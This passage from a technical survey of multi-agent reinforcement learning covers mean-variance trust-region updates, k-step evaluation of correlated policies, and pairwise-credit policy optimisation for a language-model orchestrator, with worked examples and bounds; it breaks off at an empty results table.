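At $b=0.1$ the mean stayed at its highest possible value, shown in the second column. Batteries only move power from one hour to another, so they can smooth sales without changing the average. At $b=0.5$ and $b=1$ the first microgrid also threw away some wind power, which lowered both the variance and the mean. $J$ rose at every update, as the theorem requires, and the runs converged after few updates.

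Hu and Xia then fixed $b=1$ and varied the starting point and the order of updates. In the first scenario, different starting points and orders led to different stationary points, and a check confirmed that these were strict local optima. In the second scenario, every run led to the same stationary point. For the first scenario, they advise repeating the algorithm from various starting points and keeping the best result.

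These runs provide little evidence about the tie test. It could not have improved the end points in the first scenario, because a strict local optimum has no ties to break. It could also only have switched the first microgrid, since the other two cannot change the mean. If no microgrid could throw power away, the mean would be the same for every joint policy, the extra term would vanish, and the plain algorithm would always end at a Nash equilibrium. The third version of Hu and Xia's paper, from November 2025, reports no runs or running times for the algorithm with the tie test.

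### Trust regions for unknown environments

The exact algorithm needs the transition probabilities. When these are unknown, agents have to estimate advantages from data that they collected under the current joint policy, and the estimates say little about states that a very different policy would visit. *Trust region* methods deal with this by keeping each update small. Hu and Xia extend such methods to the mean-variance objective with the bound

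$$J(\theta')-J(\theta) \;\ge\; L(\theta') \;-\; 2(\kappa-1)\,\varepsilon\,D(\theta',\theta) \;+\; b\,H^2.$$

$L(\theta')$ is the average advantage of the new actions in the states that the *old* policy visits, which the agents can estimate. $D$ is the average distance between the old and new action probabilities, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's average advantage. The constant $\kappa$ reflects how slowly the system settles into its long-run behaviour. $H$ is the part of the change in mean reward that can be guaranteed from the data, or zero if there is none. As the update gets smaller, $L$ shrinks in proportion to its size and the penalty in proportion to the square of its size, so a small enough step with positive $L$ must raise $J$.

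The method splits the advantage of a joint action into one term per agent. Each term is the extra advantage of that agent's action, given the actions of the agents before it in the order. In the coordination game at $(0,0)$ with $b=0$, the joint action $(1,1)$ has an advantage of 1, made up of −1 for agent 1's switch and +2 for agent 2's switch once agent 1 has moved. The split is exact, but it does not help the team leave $(0,0)$, because agent 1 chooses first and its switch has an advantage of −1.

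In each round of learning, the team runs its joint policy, records states, actions and rewards, and uses them to estimate the mean, variance and advantages of the adjusted reward. The agents then update in random order, each maximising its own term while keeping the average change in its action probabilities below a limit. After each update, the method multiplies every advantage by the ratio of the agent's new to its old probability for the recorded action. This weights the data for the next agent as if the earlier agents had already acted under their new policies, so the whole team can learn from one batch, whereas the exact algorithm needs a fresh evaluation for every agent.

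$J$ is guaranteed never to fall when updates subtract the penalty from the objective and use exact advantages. The practical trust-region version replaces the penalty with a fixed limit on the size of the change and estimates the advantages with neural networks, so the guarantee holds only approximately. It also drops the $bH^2$ term, which is difficult to handle. The tie test relies on that term, so this version cannot detect a profitable tie.

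Hu and Xia trained it for 20 million steps on the first scenario and on a larger one with five microgrids, each with its own turbine, demand and battery. The larger system has $6^{15}$ states, about 470 billion, which is too many for an exact table. In both scenarios, a higher $b$ gave a lower variance and a lower mean. In the first scenario at $b=1$, runs with six random seeds ended with mean rewards between 0.97 and 1.56, close to the range the exact algorithm produced. Hu and Xia attribute the spread to different stationary points. Sampling noise and small steps evidently did not lead the runs to the same result.

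## Judging a policy over several steps

The advantages that guide these updates measure how much the team gains by changing an action once and then returning to its current policy. A plan that increases reward only if the agents follow it for several steps can therefore score badly. In *Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes*, Alex DeWeese and Guannan Qu show that the policy gradient is short-sighted, or *myopic*, in the same way, and propose judging each policy over $k$ consecutive steps instead.

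### Why the gradient misses repeated changes

Suppose a policy never takes some action, and a small update gives that action probability $\varepsilon$ at every step. A run in which the agent takes it at $m$ particular steps then has a probability of at most $\varepsilon^m$. The slope of $J$ is the change in $J$ divided by $\varepsilon$, as $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero, so a run with two changed actions contributes at most about $\varepsilon^2/\varepsilon=\varepsilon$, which vanishes. The gradient reflects only runs with a single changed action, however much the team would earn from two. The same arithmetic hides $(1,1)$ from a pair at $(0,0)$ in the coordination game, where the two changed actions belong to two agents instead of two moments. (The next section covers methods that credit pairs of decisions directly.)

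This does no lasting harm if the policy can choose its action separately in every state and keeps visiting all of them. Whenever a better policy exists, changing the action in some single state improves the return, and the learner can make that change without changing its actions elsewhere. Restricted policies lack this freedom. An agent that sees only its own state must act the same way in all joint states that look alike to it, so a change that helps in one may hurt in another.

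A two-state example from Bhandari and Russo (2019), in *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods*, shows the effect with a single agent. The agent is in a left or a right state, and its actions "left" and "right" take it to the state of that name. Staying in the left state costs 1 per step, staying in the right state costs nothing, and moving costs 2. The agent must use the same probability $p$ of "right" in both states. DeWeese and Qu set $\gamma=0.8$ and start 60% of runs in the left state, which gives

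$$J(p) = -5.4 - 7.8\,p + 12\,p^2.$$

"Always right" has a return of −1.2 and "always left" has one of −5.4, but $J$ decreases as $p$ rises from 0 to 0.325. Gradient ascent from any starting $p$ below 0.325 therefore ends at "always left".

The slope of −7.8 at $p=0$ measures the effect of choosing "right" once and "left" at every other step, so it leaves out the benefit of remaining in the right state, where there is no penalty. In the left state, choosing "right" once brings a penalty of 2 for moving, 2 for coming back and 1 per step afterwards. The discounted total is 6.8, which is 1.8 more than the 5 for staying. In the right state, choosing "right" once reduces the total penalty by 1.2. Under "always left", the discounted number of visits over a run is 4.6 for the left state and 0.4 for the right one, so the slope is $-4.6\times1.8+0.4\times1.2=-7.8$.

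Bhandari and Russo attribute the bad optimum to the policy class, which contains the best policy but is not closed under state-by-state improvement. Improving "always left" separately in each state would give "stay where you are", which is outside the class because it requires knowing the current state.

### Holding one draw for several steps

The remedy treats a random policy as a probability distribution $\sigma$ over *deterministic* joint policies, which DeWeese and Qu call a *correlated policy*. Ordinary execution draws a new deterministic policy at every step and uses it for one action. The *k-step evaluation* draws less often:

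1. Draw a deterministic joint policy $\pi$ from $\sigma$.
2. Let all agents follow $\pi$ for $k$ steps, reacting to the states that occur.
3. Draw again from $\sigma$, and repeat.

Let $J_k(\sigma)$ be the expected discounted reward of this procedure, and $J_k(\sigma;s)$ the same quantity from state $s$. The *k-step Q-function* is the value of following $\pi$ for the first $k$ steps and then resuming the draws:

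$$Q_k(s,\pi)=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{k-1}\gamma^t r_t+\gamma^k J_k(\sigma;s_k)\;\Big|\;s_0=s,\ \text{follow }\pi\Big].$$

At $k=1$ this is the ordinary value of an action. As $k$ grows, it approaches the value of following $\pi$ forever. The gradient has the familiar form, with whole policies in place of actions:

$$\nabla J_k(\sigma)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma^k}\;\mathbb E_{s\sim d_k}\,\mathbb E_{\pi\sim\sigma}\big[Q_k(s,\pi)\,\nabla\log\sigma(\pi)\big].$$

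Here $d_k$ is the discounted frequency of the states in which the agents make a new draw. The learner moves $\sigma$ along this gradient. After training, the team draws one joint policy from $\sigma$ and keeps it. Each agent then runs its own part alone, so the agents no longer need shared randomness.

The method resembles *action chunking*, in which an agent commits to a sequence of $k$ actions in advance, except that a held policy still responds to each new state.

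In the two-state example, $\sigma$ puts probability $p$ on "always right" and $1-p$ on "always left". Solving for the value at the start of each window gives

$$J_k(p)=-5.4+(4.2-c_k)\,p+c_k\,p^2,\qquad c_k=\frac{3\gamma^k}{1-\gamma^k}.$$

| Window $k$ | Slope at $p=0$ | Starts that end at "always left" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −7.8 | $p<0.325$ |
| 2 | −1.13 | $p<0.106$ |
| 3 | +1.05 | none |
| 7 | +3.40 | none |

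At $k=3$ the objective rises steadily from $p=0$ to $p=1$, so the bad optimum is gone. As $k$ grows very large, the curve approaches a straight line between the two policies' values. The threshold depends on where runs start. If every run started in the left state, three steps would be slightly too few to make up for the two moves, and the agent would need $k=4$.

Holding the same draw across steps is essential. DeWeese and Qu also considered rotating through $k$ separate policies, each with its own probability of "right" and an independent draw at every step. This gives the learner more parameters, but the bad optimum remains even for large $k$, because two consecutive "rights" still need two separate small probabilities, and their product contributes nothing to the slope.

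An agent can also look past one step by planning ahead. In *Policy Gradient with Tree Search*, Koren, Kumar and colleagues (2025) replace the ordinary action value with the value of taking an action, following the best possible actions for $m$ more steps, and then following the current policy. They prove that the set of stationary points shrinks as $m$ grows. In a chain of five states with a reward only at the far end, a learner that starts by always moving away from the reward escapes once $m=4$.

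The analysis of tree search assumes that the policy can choose its action separately in each state. Agents that see only part of the state may lack the information needed to carry out the planned actions, so the plan can overstate what they could achieve. The k-step Q-function evaluates only policies that the agents can carry out. Tree search can also lower the return at first, as it did in a test where the agent had to pass next to a state with a large penalty. With exact gradients and a small enough step size, k-step ascent never lowers $J_k$, the reward the agents collect while they hold their draws.

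### What the bound guarantees

Let $G$ be the largest absolute reward in one step and $J^\star$ the value of the best deterministic joint policy that the restriction allows. DeWeese and Qu prove that at every stationary point $\sigma$ of $J_k$

$$J^\star-\mathbb E_{\pi\sim\sigma}\big[J(\pi)\big]\;\le\;\frac{8\,\gamma^k\,G}{1-\gamma}.$$

The argument takes the slope of $J_k$ at $\sigma$ in the direction of the best policy $\pi^\star$ and shows that this slope is positive whenever $\sigma$ is much worse than $\pi^\star$:

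- The slope is the average gain from holding $\pi^\star$ for one window, over the states in which draws happen, divided by $1-\gamma^k$.
- The first window starts from the initial states and carries weight $1-\gamma^k$. Averaging over initial states alone therefore changes the result by at most $4\gamma^kG/(1-\gamma)$.
- Holding $\pi^\star$ for one window differs from holding it forever only after step $k$, which adds an error of at most $2\gamma^kG/(1-\gamma)$.
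- At a stationary point the slope cannot be positive, so $J_k(\sigma)$ is within $6\gamma^kG/(1-\gamma)$ of $J^\star$.
- Keeping one draw forever instead of redrawing costs at most another $2\gamma^kG/(1-\gamma)$.

Unlike gradient domination, this bound contains no ratio of visit frequencies, so it covers learners whose current policy never reaches the valuable states. In one of the paper's examples, an agent that sees everything starts in the middle of a seven-cell corridor. The left end gives a reward of 1 per step. The right end gives 20, but the agent must first cross two cells with a penalty of 3 each. A policy of always going left never visits the right side, and changing any single action doesn't improve it, so ordinary gradient ascent stays there. Following "always right" for three steps is enough to improve on that policy from the starting cell.

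The same inequality also gives a rate. If $\beta$ bounds the curvature of $J_k$, projected gradient ascent with step $1/\beta$ satisfies after $T$ updates

$$J^\star-\mathbb E_{\pi\sim\sigma_T}\big[J(\pi)\big]\;\le\;\frac{8\gamma^kG}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\beta}{2T}\,\|\sigma^\star-\sigma_0\|^2,$$

where $\sigma_0$ is the starting distribution and $\sigma^\star$ puts all its weight on $\pi^\star$. The squared distance is at most 2, so the second term never exceeds $\beta/T$. For smooth functions in general, gradient methods guarantee only that the gradient's length falls like $1/\sqrt T$, and a later section returns to the lower bounds behind that rate. A longer window also flattens the objective. In the two-state example the curvature falls from 24 at $k=1$ to 6.3 at $k=3$, which permits steps almost four times as large.

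For short windows, however, the bound is uninformative. All values lie between $-G/(1-\gamma)$ and $G/(1-\gamma)$, so no gap can exceed $2G/(1-\gamma)$, and the bound falls below this limit only when $\gamma^k<1/4$. With $\gamma=0.8$, this first happens at $k=7$. In the two-state example, $G=2$, so the largest possible gap is 20, while the bound is 21.0 at $k=6$ and 16.8 at $k=7$. The smallest $k$ that meets the condition rises to 14 for $\gamma=0.9$ and 138 for $\gamma=0.99$.

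Even at $k=7$ the bound does not exclude "always left", which is only 4.2 worse than "always right". That takes $k=14$, although the bad optimum vanished at $k=3$. (Adding 1 to every reward halves $G$ without changing which policy is better, and lowers the 14 to 11.)

### Two-agent examples

DeWeese and Qu calculate k-step advantages exactly at a bad stationary point in two multi-agent simulations, both with $\gamma=0.9$. They do not train any agents.

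In *number matching*, each of two agents is in state 0 or 1, sees only its own state, and picks its next state. The team earns 3 if both pick 0, 10 if both pick 1, and nothing otherwise, and it loses 5 for each agent that switches. Each agent has four deterministic policies (always 0, always 1, stay, flip), so there are 16 joint policies. The value $J$ is 24.2 if both agents always pick 0 and 95.8 if both always pick 1.

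If both agents start at 0 and follow "both always 1" for $k$ steps, they lose 3 on the first step because the switching penalties cancel the reward of 10. They gain 7 on each of the remaining $k-1$ steps, then lose 10 on the following step because both incur the switching penalties again when they switch back.

| Window | Discounted gains and losses | Total |
|---|---|---|
| $k=1$ | $-3-9$ | −12 |
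| $k=2$ | $-3+6.3-8.1$ | −4.8 |
| $k=3$ | $-3+6.3+5.67-7.29$ | +1.68 |

Averaged over all the states, the advantage of the better joint policy also turns positive at $k=3$.

In *button press*, one agent moves among positions 1, 2 and 3 and the other among 5, 6 and 7, with a wall between them. The agents receive a reward of 5 per step for staying at the centre, (3,5), and 18 for staying at the outer ends, (1,7). The penalty for leaving is 25 at the centre and 12 at the ends. The agents see each other only at the centre. Each has 24 deterministic policies, so there are 576 joint policies. The joint policy of heading for the centre is a stationary point with $J=41.7$, while heading for the ends gives $J=152.2$.

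Lengthening the window here first lowers the average advantage of the better policy, from −30.9 at $k=1$ to −46.3 at $k=2$, because a two-step window closes just as agents from the centre reach the ends, and they are then penalised for leaving again. After that, the advantage rises and becomes positive at $k=7$.

That figure overstates the window the team needs, for two reasons. First, the calculation weights states by how often ordinary execution visits them, whereas the gradient theorem uses the states in which draws happen. With the theorem's weights, the advantage turns positive at $k=6$. Second, the calculation considers only the best joint policy. Another of the 576 joint policies keeps the agents at the centre if they begin there and sends them to the ends otherwise. It loses nothing at the centre, and over a three-step window it gains about 5 on average from the other eight starting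 positions. The bad point therefore stops being stationary at $k=3$. If the team adopts this policy, $J$ rises to 144.4, and leaving the centre is then beneficial even with $k=1$.

| Example | Deterministic joint policies | Best policy first shows an advantage, according to DeWeese and Qu | Bound first excludes the bad point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two states | 2 | $k=3$ | $k=14$ |
| Number matching | 16 | $k=3$ | $k=23$ |
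| Button press | 576 | $k=7$ | $k=28$ |

### What training has to represent

The proofs assume that training can use *every* distribution over the allowed deterministic joint policies. For a team, the proofs depend heavily on this assumption, because such distributions can correlate the agents. In the coordination game, the assumption alone is enough to stop $(0,0)$ from being a trap, even with $k=1$, because it gives the learner the same freedom as the single controller of the first section.

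If each agent instead drew its own action independently and held it for $k$ steps, the objective would be a multiple of $3xy-x-y$ for every $k$, and $(0,0)$ would remain a trap. In number matching, too, an agent that changes policy alone loses reward however long it persists, so with independent draws "both always 0" stays stationary at any $k$. Number matching needs both a longer window, to coordinate each agent's decisions over time, and correlated draws, to coordinate the agents with one another.

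A team can do as well without correlating its members' random choices as with it. Yüksel and Saldi (2016), in *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures and Optimal Solutions*, prove this for one-shot teams in which each member acts on its own observation. The mixtures of deterministic team policies form a convex set on which the expected cost is linear, so some deterministic policy is at least as good as any mixture. The policies in which members randomise independently don't form a convex set.

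Over many steps, though, a random policy can beat every deterministic one when agents cannot tell states apart, and the bound only covers comparisons with deterministic policies. Suppose an agent cannot distinguish states A and B. Action $a$ earns 1 in A and moves it to B, action $b$ earns 1 in B and moves it to A, and the wrong action earns nothing and leaves it in place. A deterministic policy earns 1 at most once. An agent that picks at random at every step earns 0.5 per step on average, or 2.5 in total at $\gamma=0.8$. If it holds each draw for three steps, the total falls to about 1.02, so a longer window would steer training away from the better behaviour.

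The main practical obstacle is the number of joint policies. If $n$ agents each have $m$ states of their own and $A$ actions, there are $A^{mn}$ joint policies. For five agents with ten states and four actions each, that is $4^{50}$, or about $10^{30}$, and the exact gradient has one entry for each joint policy.

Some computational burden of this kind is unavoidable. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013) proves that planning for two or more agents with partial observations over a finite horizon is NEXP-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it in general. The problem can be hard even for a single decision. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis show in *On the Complexity of Designing Distributed Protocols* that deciding whether two agents can always make compatible choices without communicating is NP-complete once one of them has three options. The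 $1/T$ rate is consistent with these results because it counts updates, and each update may have to process exponentially many policies.

When all agents see the full state, a team can represent correlated behaviour much more efficiently. *Towards Global Optimality in Cooperative MARL with the Transformation And Distillation Framework* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2022) has agents choose in sequence during training, each seeing the choices already made. The team then acts as one decision maker that takes $n$ small decisions per step, so any single-agent method with a guarantee of optimality keeps that guarantee. Afterwards, each agent learns to imitate its part of the team's behaviour. In combat scenarios from the game StarCraft II, this approach beat MAPPO, a standard method with independent policies, on four of the six maps featured in the paper. On a map designed to have a tempting inferior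 strategy, it escaped that strategy after 4 million steps, while MAPPO did not. The guarantee requires full observation, so it doesn't cover agents like those in number matching.

### The price of a longer window

Evaluating a policy takes more steps as $k$ increases. If the environment is deterministic and the learner has an estimate of $J_k(\sigma;s)$, one simulated run of $k$ steps gives $Q_k(s,\pi)$. In a random environment, the learner has to average many such runs. Agents that learn from their own experience also make fewer draws as $k$ increases, with 1,000 draws in a thousand steps at $k=1$ but only 143 at $k=7$.

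As $k$ grows very large, $Q_k$ approaches the full value of each joint policy, and the method becomes a brute-force search that computes every value and picks the highest. It saves work only if a moderate window is enough, and we cannot use the bound to find such a window in advance. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $G=1$, guaranteeing a gap of 1 takes $k=666$, several times the roughly 100 steps over which discounted rewards matter.

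*Parameter-based exploration*, an established method, already works near this limit. It adds random noise to the parameters of a deterministic policy at the start of each run and keeps the resulting policy until the run ends. It stores only the centre of its noise distribution, so it avoids the exponential list, but it cannot use every distribution. *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* (Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues, 2024) compares this method with adding noise to every action separately. It proves that both approaches reach the best deterministic policy under a form of gradient domination, but the two-state example violates this assumption at $k=1$.

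For large problems, DeWeese and Qu suggest representing $\sigma$ with a diffusion model, a neural network that generates samples by gradually removing noise. Their guarantees would apply only to the extent that the model can represent the distributions the theorems assume. If the model generated each agent's policy independently, the trap at $(0,0)$ would return.

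## Crediting pairs of decisions together

Holding a joint policy for several steps gives a learner credit for changes that help only when the agents repeat them, but the method's guarantees require a probability for every possible joint policy. *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* (Kaixuan Liu and Guojun Xiong, November 2026) keeps ordinary policies and changes the training objective instead. It supplements the usual credit for each decision with a term for every pair of decisions in the same run.

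### Splitting a gain into single and joint effects

Let $\pi$ be the current policy, which generates the data, and $\pi'$ a candidate to replace it. For the action $a_t$ taken in state $s_t$ at step $t$, the relative change in its probability is

$$\delta_t = \frac{\pi'(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)} - 1.$$

The first $t$ steps of a run are $(1+\delta_1)\cdots(1+\delta_t)$ times as likely under $\pi'$ as under $\pi$, because the environment behaves the same way under both. Weighting each reward $r_t$ by this product therefore gives the candidate's expected reward from the current policy's runs:

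$$J(\pi')-J(\pi)=\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_t\Big(\prod_{i\le t}(1+\delta_i)-1\Big)r_t\Big].$$

Multiplying out the product leaves one term for every single step, every pair of steps, every triple, and so on. The term for a pair $i<t$ multiplies all rewards from step $t$ onward. Since $\delta_t$ averages to zero in each state, subtracting the value of the state changes nothing, and the advantage $A_t$ of the action at step $t$ can stand in for those rewards. The result is

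$$J(\pi')-J(\pi)=\underbrace{\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_t\delta_tA_t\Big]}_{\text{single decisions}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{i<t}\delta_i\delta_tA_t\Big]}_{\text{pairs}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{h<i<t}\delta_h\delta_i\delta_tA_t\Big]}_{\text{triples}}+\cdots$$

A run of $H$ steps gives at most $H$ terms, and their sum is exact. The proof assumes that the state records everything that has happened in the run. A learner can estimate the terms from its own runs only if the current policy sometimes takes each action that the candidate policy uses.

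The coordination game fits this form if agent 2 acts after agent 1 without observing its choice. If both agents raise their probability of action 1 from $p$ to $p+a$, the single-decision term is $2a(3p-1)$ and the pairwise term is $3a^2$. The expansion has no further terms because there are only two decisions.

At the saddle, $p=1/3$, the single-decision term is zero for every $a$. For $a=0.1$, $\delta$ is 0.3 when an agent plays action 1 and −0.15 when it plays action 0. Both agents play action 1 in one ninth of runs, which contribute $\tfrac19\times0.3^2\times1=0.01$ to the pairwise term. Runs in which they play different actions contribute $\tfrac49\times(0.3\times-0.15)\times(-1)=0.02$. The sum is 0.03, or $3a^2$.

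### What the standard objective leaves out

Most policy optimisation methods use the single-decision term as their objective. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) notes that this term matches the true objective to first order, and *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes the same for training language models.

Liu and Xiong show that, at the current policy, the single-decision term has the same gradient as $J$, and the pairwise term accounts for the whole difference in curvature between that term and $J$. Triples and higher terms affect neither the gradient nor the curvature there. In the coordination game, if the agents change their probabilities by $a$ and $b$, the pairwise term is $3ab$, and its curvature makes $(1/3,1/3)$ a saddle.

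A trust region does not solve this problem. The guarantee of Schulman and colleagues subtracts a penalty proportional to the square of the policy change, so where the single-decision term is zero, the guaranteed gain is never positive, even if the true gain is. The sequential trust-region updates described earlier account for changes that previous agents have made, but the first agent to move still needs a gain of its own.

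Probine, Low and colleagues (2026) give an example with continuous actions in *When Should Agents Coordinate in Differentiable Sequential Decision Problems?* Two robots choose positions $x$ and $y$ on a line and try to minimise

$$\tfrac12(x^2+y^2)+\exp\!\big(-((x-y)/1.5)^2\big),$$

which charges them for moving and for being close together. At $(0,0)$ the cost is 1, and either robot raises it by moving alone, because the curvature in each robot's own position is +0.11. The curvature along the direction in which they move apart is −0.78, and by moving apart they can lower the cost to 0.886. Each robot finds itself at a local minimum, while the pair is at a saddle.

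Information about each agent separately is not enough to determine whether a joint change is good. Liu and Xiong prove this with two problems that differ only in the sign of the pairwise term. Suppose each agent loses 0.05 by switching alone in both problems, but switching together gains 0.15 in the first and loses 0.35 in the second. A rule that uses only the agents' individual credits, the sizes of their changes and the number of times they act must act the same way in both. If it makes the joint switch with probability $q$, it forgoes $0.15(1-q)$ on average in the first problem and loses $0.35q$ on average in the second. In at least one of them, it therefore falls short of the best result by at least 0.075, half of the 0.15 gain attainable in the first.

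Pairwise objectives have a precedent in single-agent learning. *Taylor Expansion Policy Optimization* (Tang, Valko and Munos, 2020) derives an infinite series for discounted rewards that converges if the action probabilities in each state change by less than $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$ in total, which is about 0.01 for $\gamma=0.99$. On 57 Atari video games, adding the second-order term led to faster learning and higher average scores than the first-order objective alone, even though the training data came from nearly up-to-date policies. With older data, scores fell more slowly than they did under the first-order objective.

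### The IAPO algorithm

Liu and Xiong apply the expansion to an *orchestrator*, a learned policy that coordinates several frozen language models, called workers. At each decision, it either calls a worker and chooses which earlier outputs that worker may read, or stops and submits an answer. It earns a score for the answer minus the cost of the calls. Only the orchestrator learns, so each pair consists of two of its own decisions.

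Their method, *Interaction-Aware Policy Optimization* (IAPO), works in rounds:

1. Run the current orchestrator and record its decisions and rewards.
2. For each step size $\eta$ on a short list, such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1, train a score $f(s,a)$ between −1 and 1. The score defines the candidate policy
$$\pi'(a\mid s)=\pi(a\mid s)\big(1+\eta\,u(s,a)\big),\qquad u(s,a)=\tfrac12\Big(f(s,a)-\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s)f(s,a')\Big).$$
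3. In this training, maximise the average over recorded runs of
$$Z=\sum_t\delta_t\Big(1+\sum_{i<t}\delta_i\Big)(G_t-b),$$
where $G_t$ is the total reward from step $t$ onward and $b$ is a constant that reduces noise.
4. Collect fresh runs of the current policy and compute a cautious lower bound on each candidate's gain. Adopt the candidate with the highest bound if that bound is positive, and stop otherwise.

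The update keeps every $\delta_t$ between $-\eta$ and $\eta$. PPO instead clips the ratio in the objective, which limits the incentive to change the policy but does not bound the change. The average of $Z$ is the sum of the single-decision and pairwise terms. The inner sum is a running total of the $\delta_i$, so the computation takes time linear in the length of the run, even though the number of pairs grows quadratically.

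Ignoring triples and higher terms causes an error of at most

$$\epsilon(\eta)=\overline G\sum_{m=3}^{D}\binom Dm\Big(\frac\eta2\Big)^m.$$

Here $D$ is the largest number of orchestrator decisions in a run, and $\overline G$ bounds the total absolute reward. With five decisions and $\eta=0.25$, the bound is 2.1% of $\overline G$. Without the pairwise term, the sum would start at $m=2$ and the bound would be 17.7%. The bound grows quickly with the number of decisions, and keeping it at 2.1% for a run of 50 decisions requires a step about thirteen times smaller.

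To check updates on fresh data, IAPO computes two lower bounds and keeps the higher one. The first averages $Z$ over the fresh runs and subtracts both a margin for sampling error and the truncation bound $\epsilon(\eta)$. The second uses the full product of ratios, which is noisier but has no truncation error, so it subtracts only a margin for sampling error. Liu and Xiong set a total error probability, such as 5%, and allot half as much of it to each new round as to the one before. With the remaining probability, every update that the algorithm accepts raises $J$.

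Siboni (2026), in *Free Everywhere, Exact on Trees*, tested the full product of the earlier ratios on sequences of six choices. Its estimate of the gain had no bias, but its mean squared error was about ten times that of the single-decision objective. Raising the product to the power 0.25 gave the lowest error, about a third below that of the single-decision objective, and brought the update closer to the true gradient. In harder scheduling tasks, the correction sped up learning when Siboni used it only for a short early phase in which the learner reused each batch heavily. Using it throughout made no difference or did harm.

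### Leaving a stationary point

For a fixed score, the single-decision term is $\eta\mu_1$ and the pairwise term is $\eta^2\mu_2$, where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ do not depend on the step size. Liu and Xiong prove that if $\mu_1=0$ and $\mu_2>0$, then every step $\eta\le1$ with $\eta\,\epsilon(1)\le\mu_2/2$ satisfies

$$J(\pi')-J(\pi)\ge\tfrac12\,\eta^2\mu_2.$$

The gradient gives no direction at such a point, but a joint change of several decisions still improves the policy by a guaranteed amount. (If $\mu_1>0$, small steps gain at least $\eta\mu_1/2$.)

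In the coordination game, the largest bounded update changes a probability $p$ by $p(1-p)$. At the saddle, this moves both agents from $1/3$ to $5/9$ and raises $J$ by $4/27$, or about 0.148. Two more such updates bring both to 0.80 and then 0.96. Noisy gradient play needed 160 to 185 steps from a typical push, but with a much smaller step size of 0.01.

The theorem assumes a score with $\mu_2>0$, but gradient ascent might not find one. If the score starts at zero, every $\delta_t$ is also zero and the pairwise term has zero slope. Fitting the score then also starts at a saddle point, so the score needs to be initialised randomly.

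Moving both agents down by $a$ from the saddle also gains $3a^2$, and below the saddle, moving towards $(0,0)$ is better than moving up. From $(p,p)$, a joint upward move gains only if $3(2p+a)>2$. A joint downward move of the same size leaves the pairwise term unchanged but reverses the sign of the single-decision term, making it positive for $p<1/3$.

| Start $p$ | Largest bounded change $a$ | Gain from moving up | Gain from moving down |
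|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | −0.102 | 0.150 |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.090 | 0.174 |
| 1/3 | 0.222 | 0.148 | 0.148 |
| 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.269 | 0.077 |

At $p=0.3$ the upward move is an improvement, though the single-decision term would reject it. IAPO would still choose the downward move because it gains more. The bounded updates therefore leave the saddle, but not necessarily for the better basin. For agents with equal probabilities, the dividing line stays at $1/3$, as under gradient play.

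The pairwise term is also hard to estimate when an action is rare, because the runs that matter are those in which both agents try it. Liu and Xiong show that $1/\big(0.45\,p^2(1-p)^2\big)$ runs are enough to identify the sign of the pairwise term with 95% probability. That is 45 runs at the saddle, 274 at $p=0.1$ and nearly 23,000 at $p=0.01$. The guarantee for the check on fresh data requires far more runs. At the saddle, with $b=0$ and three step sizes on the list, their general theorem needs about 650,000 fresh runs to guarantee that the algorithm accepts an update, although fewer may be enough.

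Crediting only single decisions and pairs also leaves flatter saddle points in place. In the odd-number game, where three agents must change together, moving all three probabilities from $1/2$ to $1/2+a$ raises the expected return by $8a^3$. The single-decision and pairwise terms are both zero, so the estimate that IAPO maximises is the same for every candidate.

### Controlled tasks

Liu and Xiong tested the theory on three tasks small enough for them to enumerate every possible run. In each task, one probability governs several yes-or-no decisions. They repeated each experiment 500 times at each sample size.

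The first task is the coordination game at its saddle point. The single-decision objective gives every candidate a value of zero and keeps the starting policy, while the pairwise objective takes the full step and gains 0.148.

In the second task, two decisions partly duplicate each other. Each "yes" adds 0.3 to the reward, but two together incur a penalty of 1, so a double "yes" gives −0.4. A step of size $s$ gains $0.032s-0.0256s^2$. The single-decision objective includes only the first term and takes the full step ($s=1$), which gains 0.0064. The pairwise objective takes half a step ($s=1/2$) and gains 0.0096. The pairwise term helps here by preventing an overshoot rather than by revealing a new direction.

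The third task has six decisions. The reward is 1 if at least three of them are "yes" and 0 otherwise, minus 0.05 for each "yes". The pairwise objective predicts a gain of 0.423 for the full step, while the true gain is 0.356. The truncation bound of 1.728 is far larger than either, so a check based on $Z$ alone accepts only a smaller step, with a gain of 0.087. The check with the full product accepts the full step once it has 4,096 fresh runs. Across 6,000 validation runs, the algorithm never accepted a harmful update.

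### Language-model benchmarks

The larger experiments used five standard sets of problems: GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH (competition mathematics), DROP (questions about a passage that require counting or arithmetic), and MBPP and HumanEval (short programs). Liu and Xiong mixed each problem with 30 to 90 items from other problems, so that a single model reading everything would do worse than a team. Every worker was a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small open model.

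The orchestrator made up to five decisions, or four on code, choosing among roles such as an evidence finder, an analyst, a checker and a selector. On code it could also call a tool that tests and repairs programs. The reward was accuracy minus a penalty for each *token*, the unit of text that a model reads or writes. Training started from a uniformly random policy and took one round, with 6,400 runs for fitting and 8,000 for validation.

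Bounded updates help little when good behaviour requires a specific sequence of choices. Suppose the current policy follows the best plan once in 2,000 runs. With five decisions, a bounded update can multiply that frequency by at most 32, so it captures at most 1.6% of the plan's benefit. IAPO therefore also considers *leaps*, policies that almost always follow one complete plan. It ranks all 2,016 plans (432 on code) by their estimated single and pairwise effects, then tests the few top-ranked plans in fresh runs. These tests compare each plan's actual reward with the current policy's, so they remain valid even if the ranking is inaccurate. The orchestrator's final policies on the benchmarks were leaps, far outside the range where the truncation bound is informative.

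To isolate the effect of the pairwise term, Liu and Xiong removed it from the fitting and the ranking and left everything else unchanged. The table shows accuracy (%) and tokens per problem (in thousands), with one attempt at each problem.

| Benchmark | Accuracy with pairs | Accuracy without pairs | Tokens with pairs | Tokens without pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
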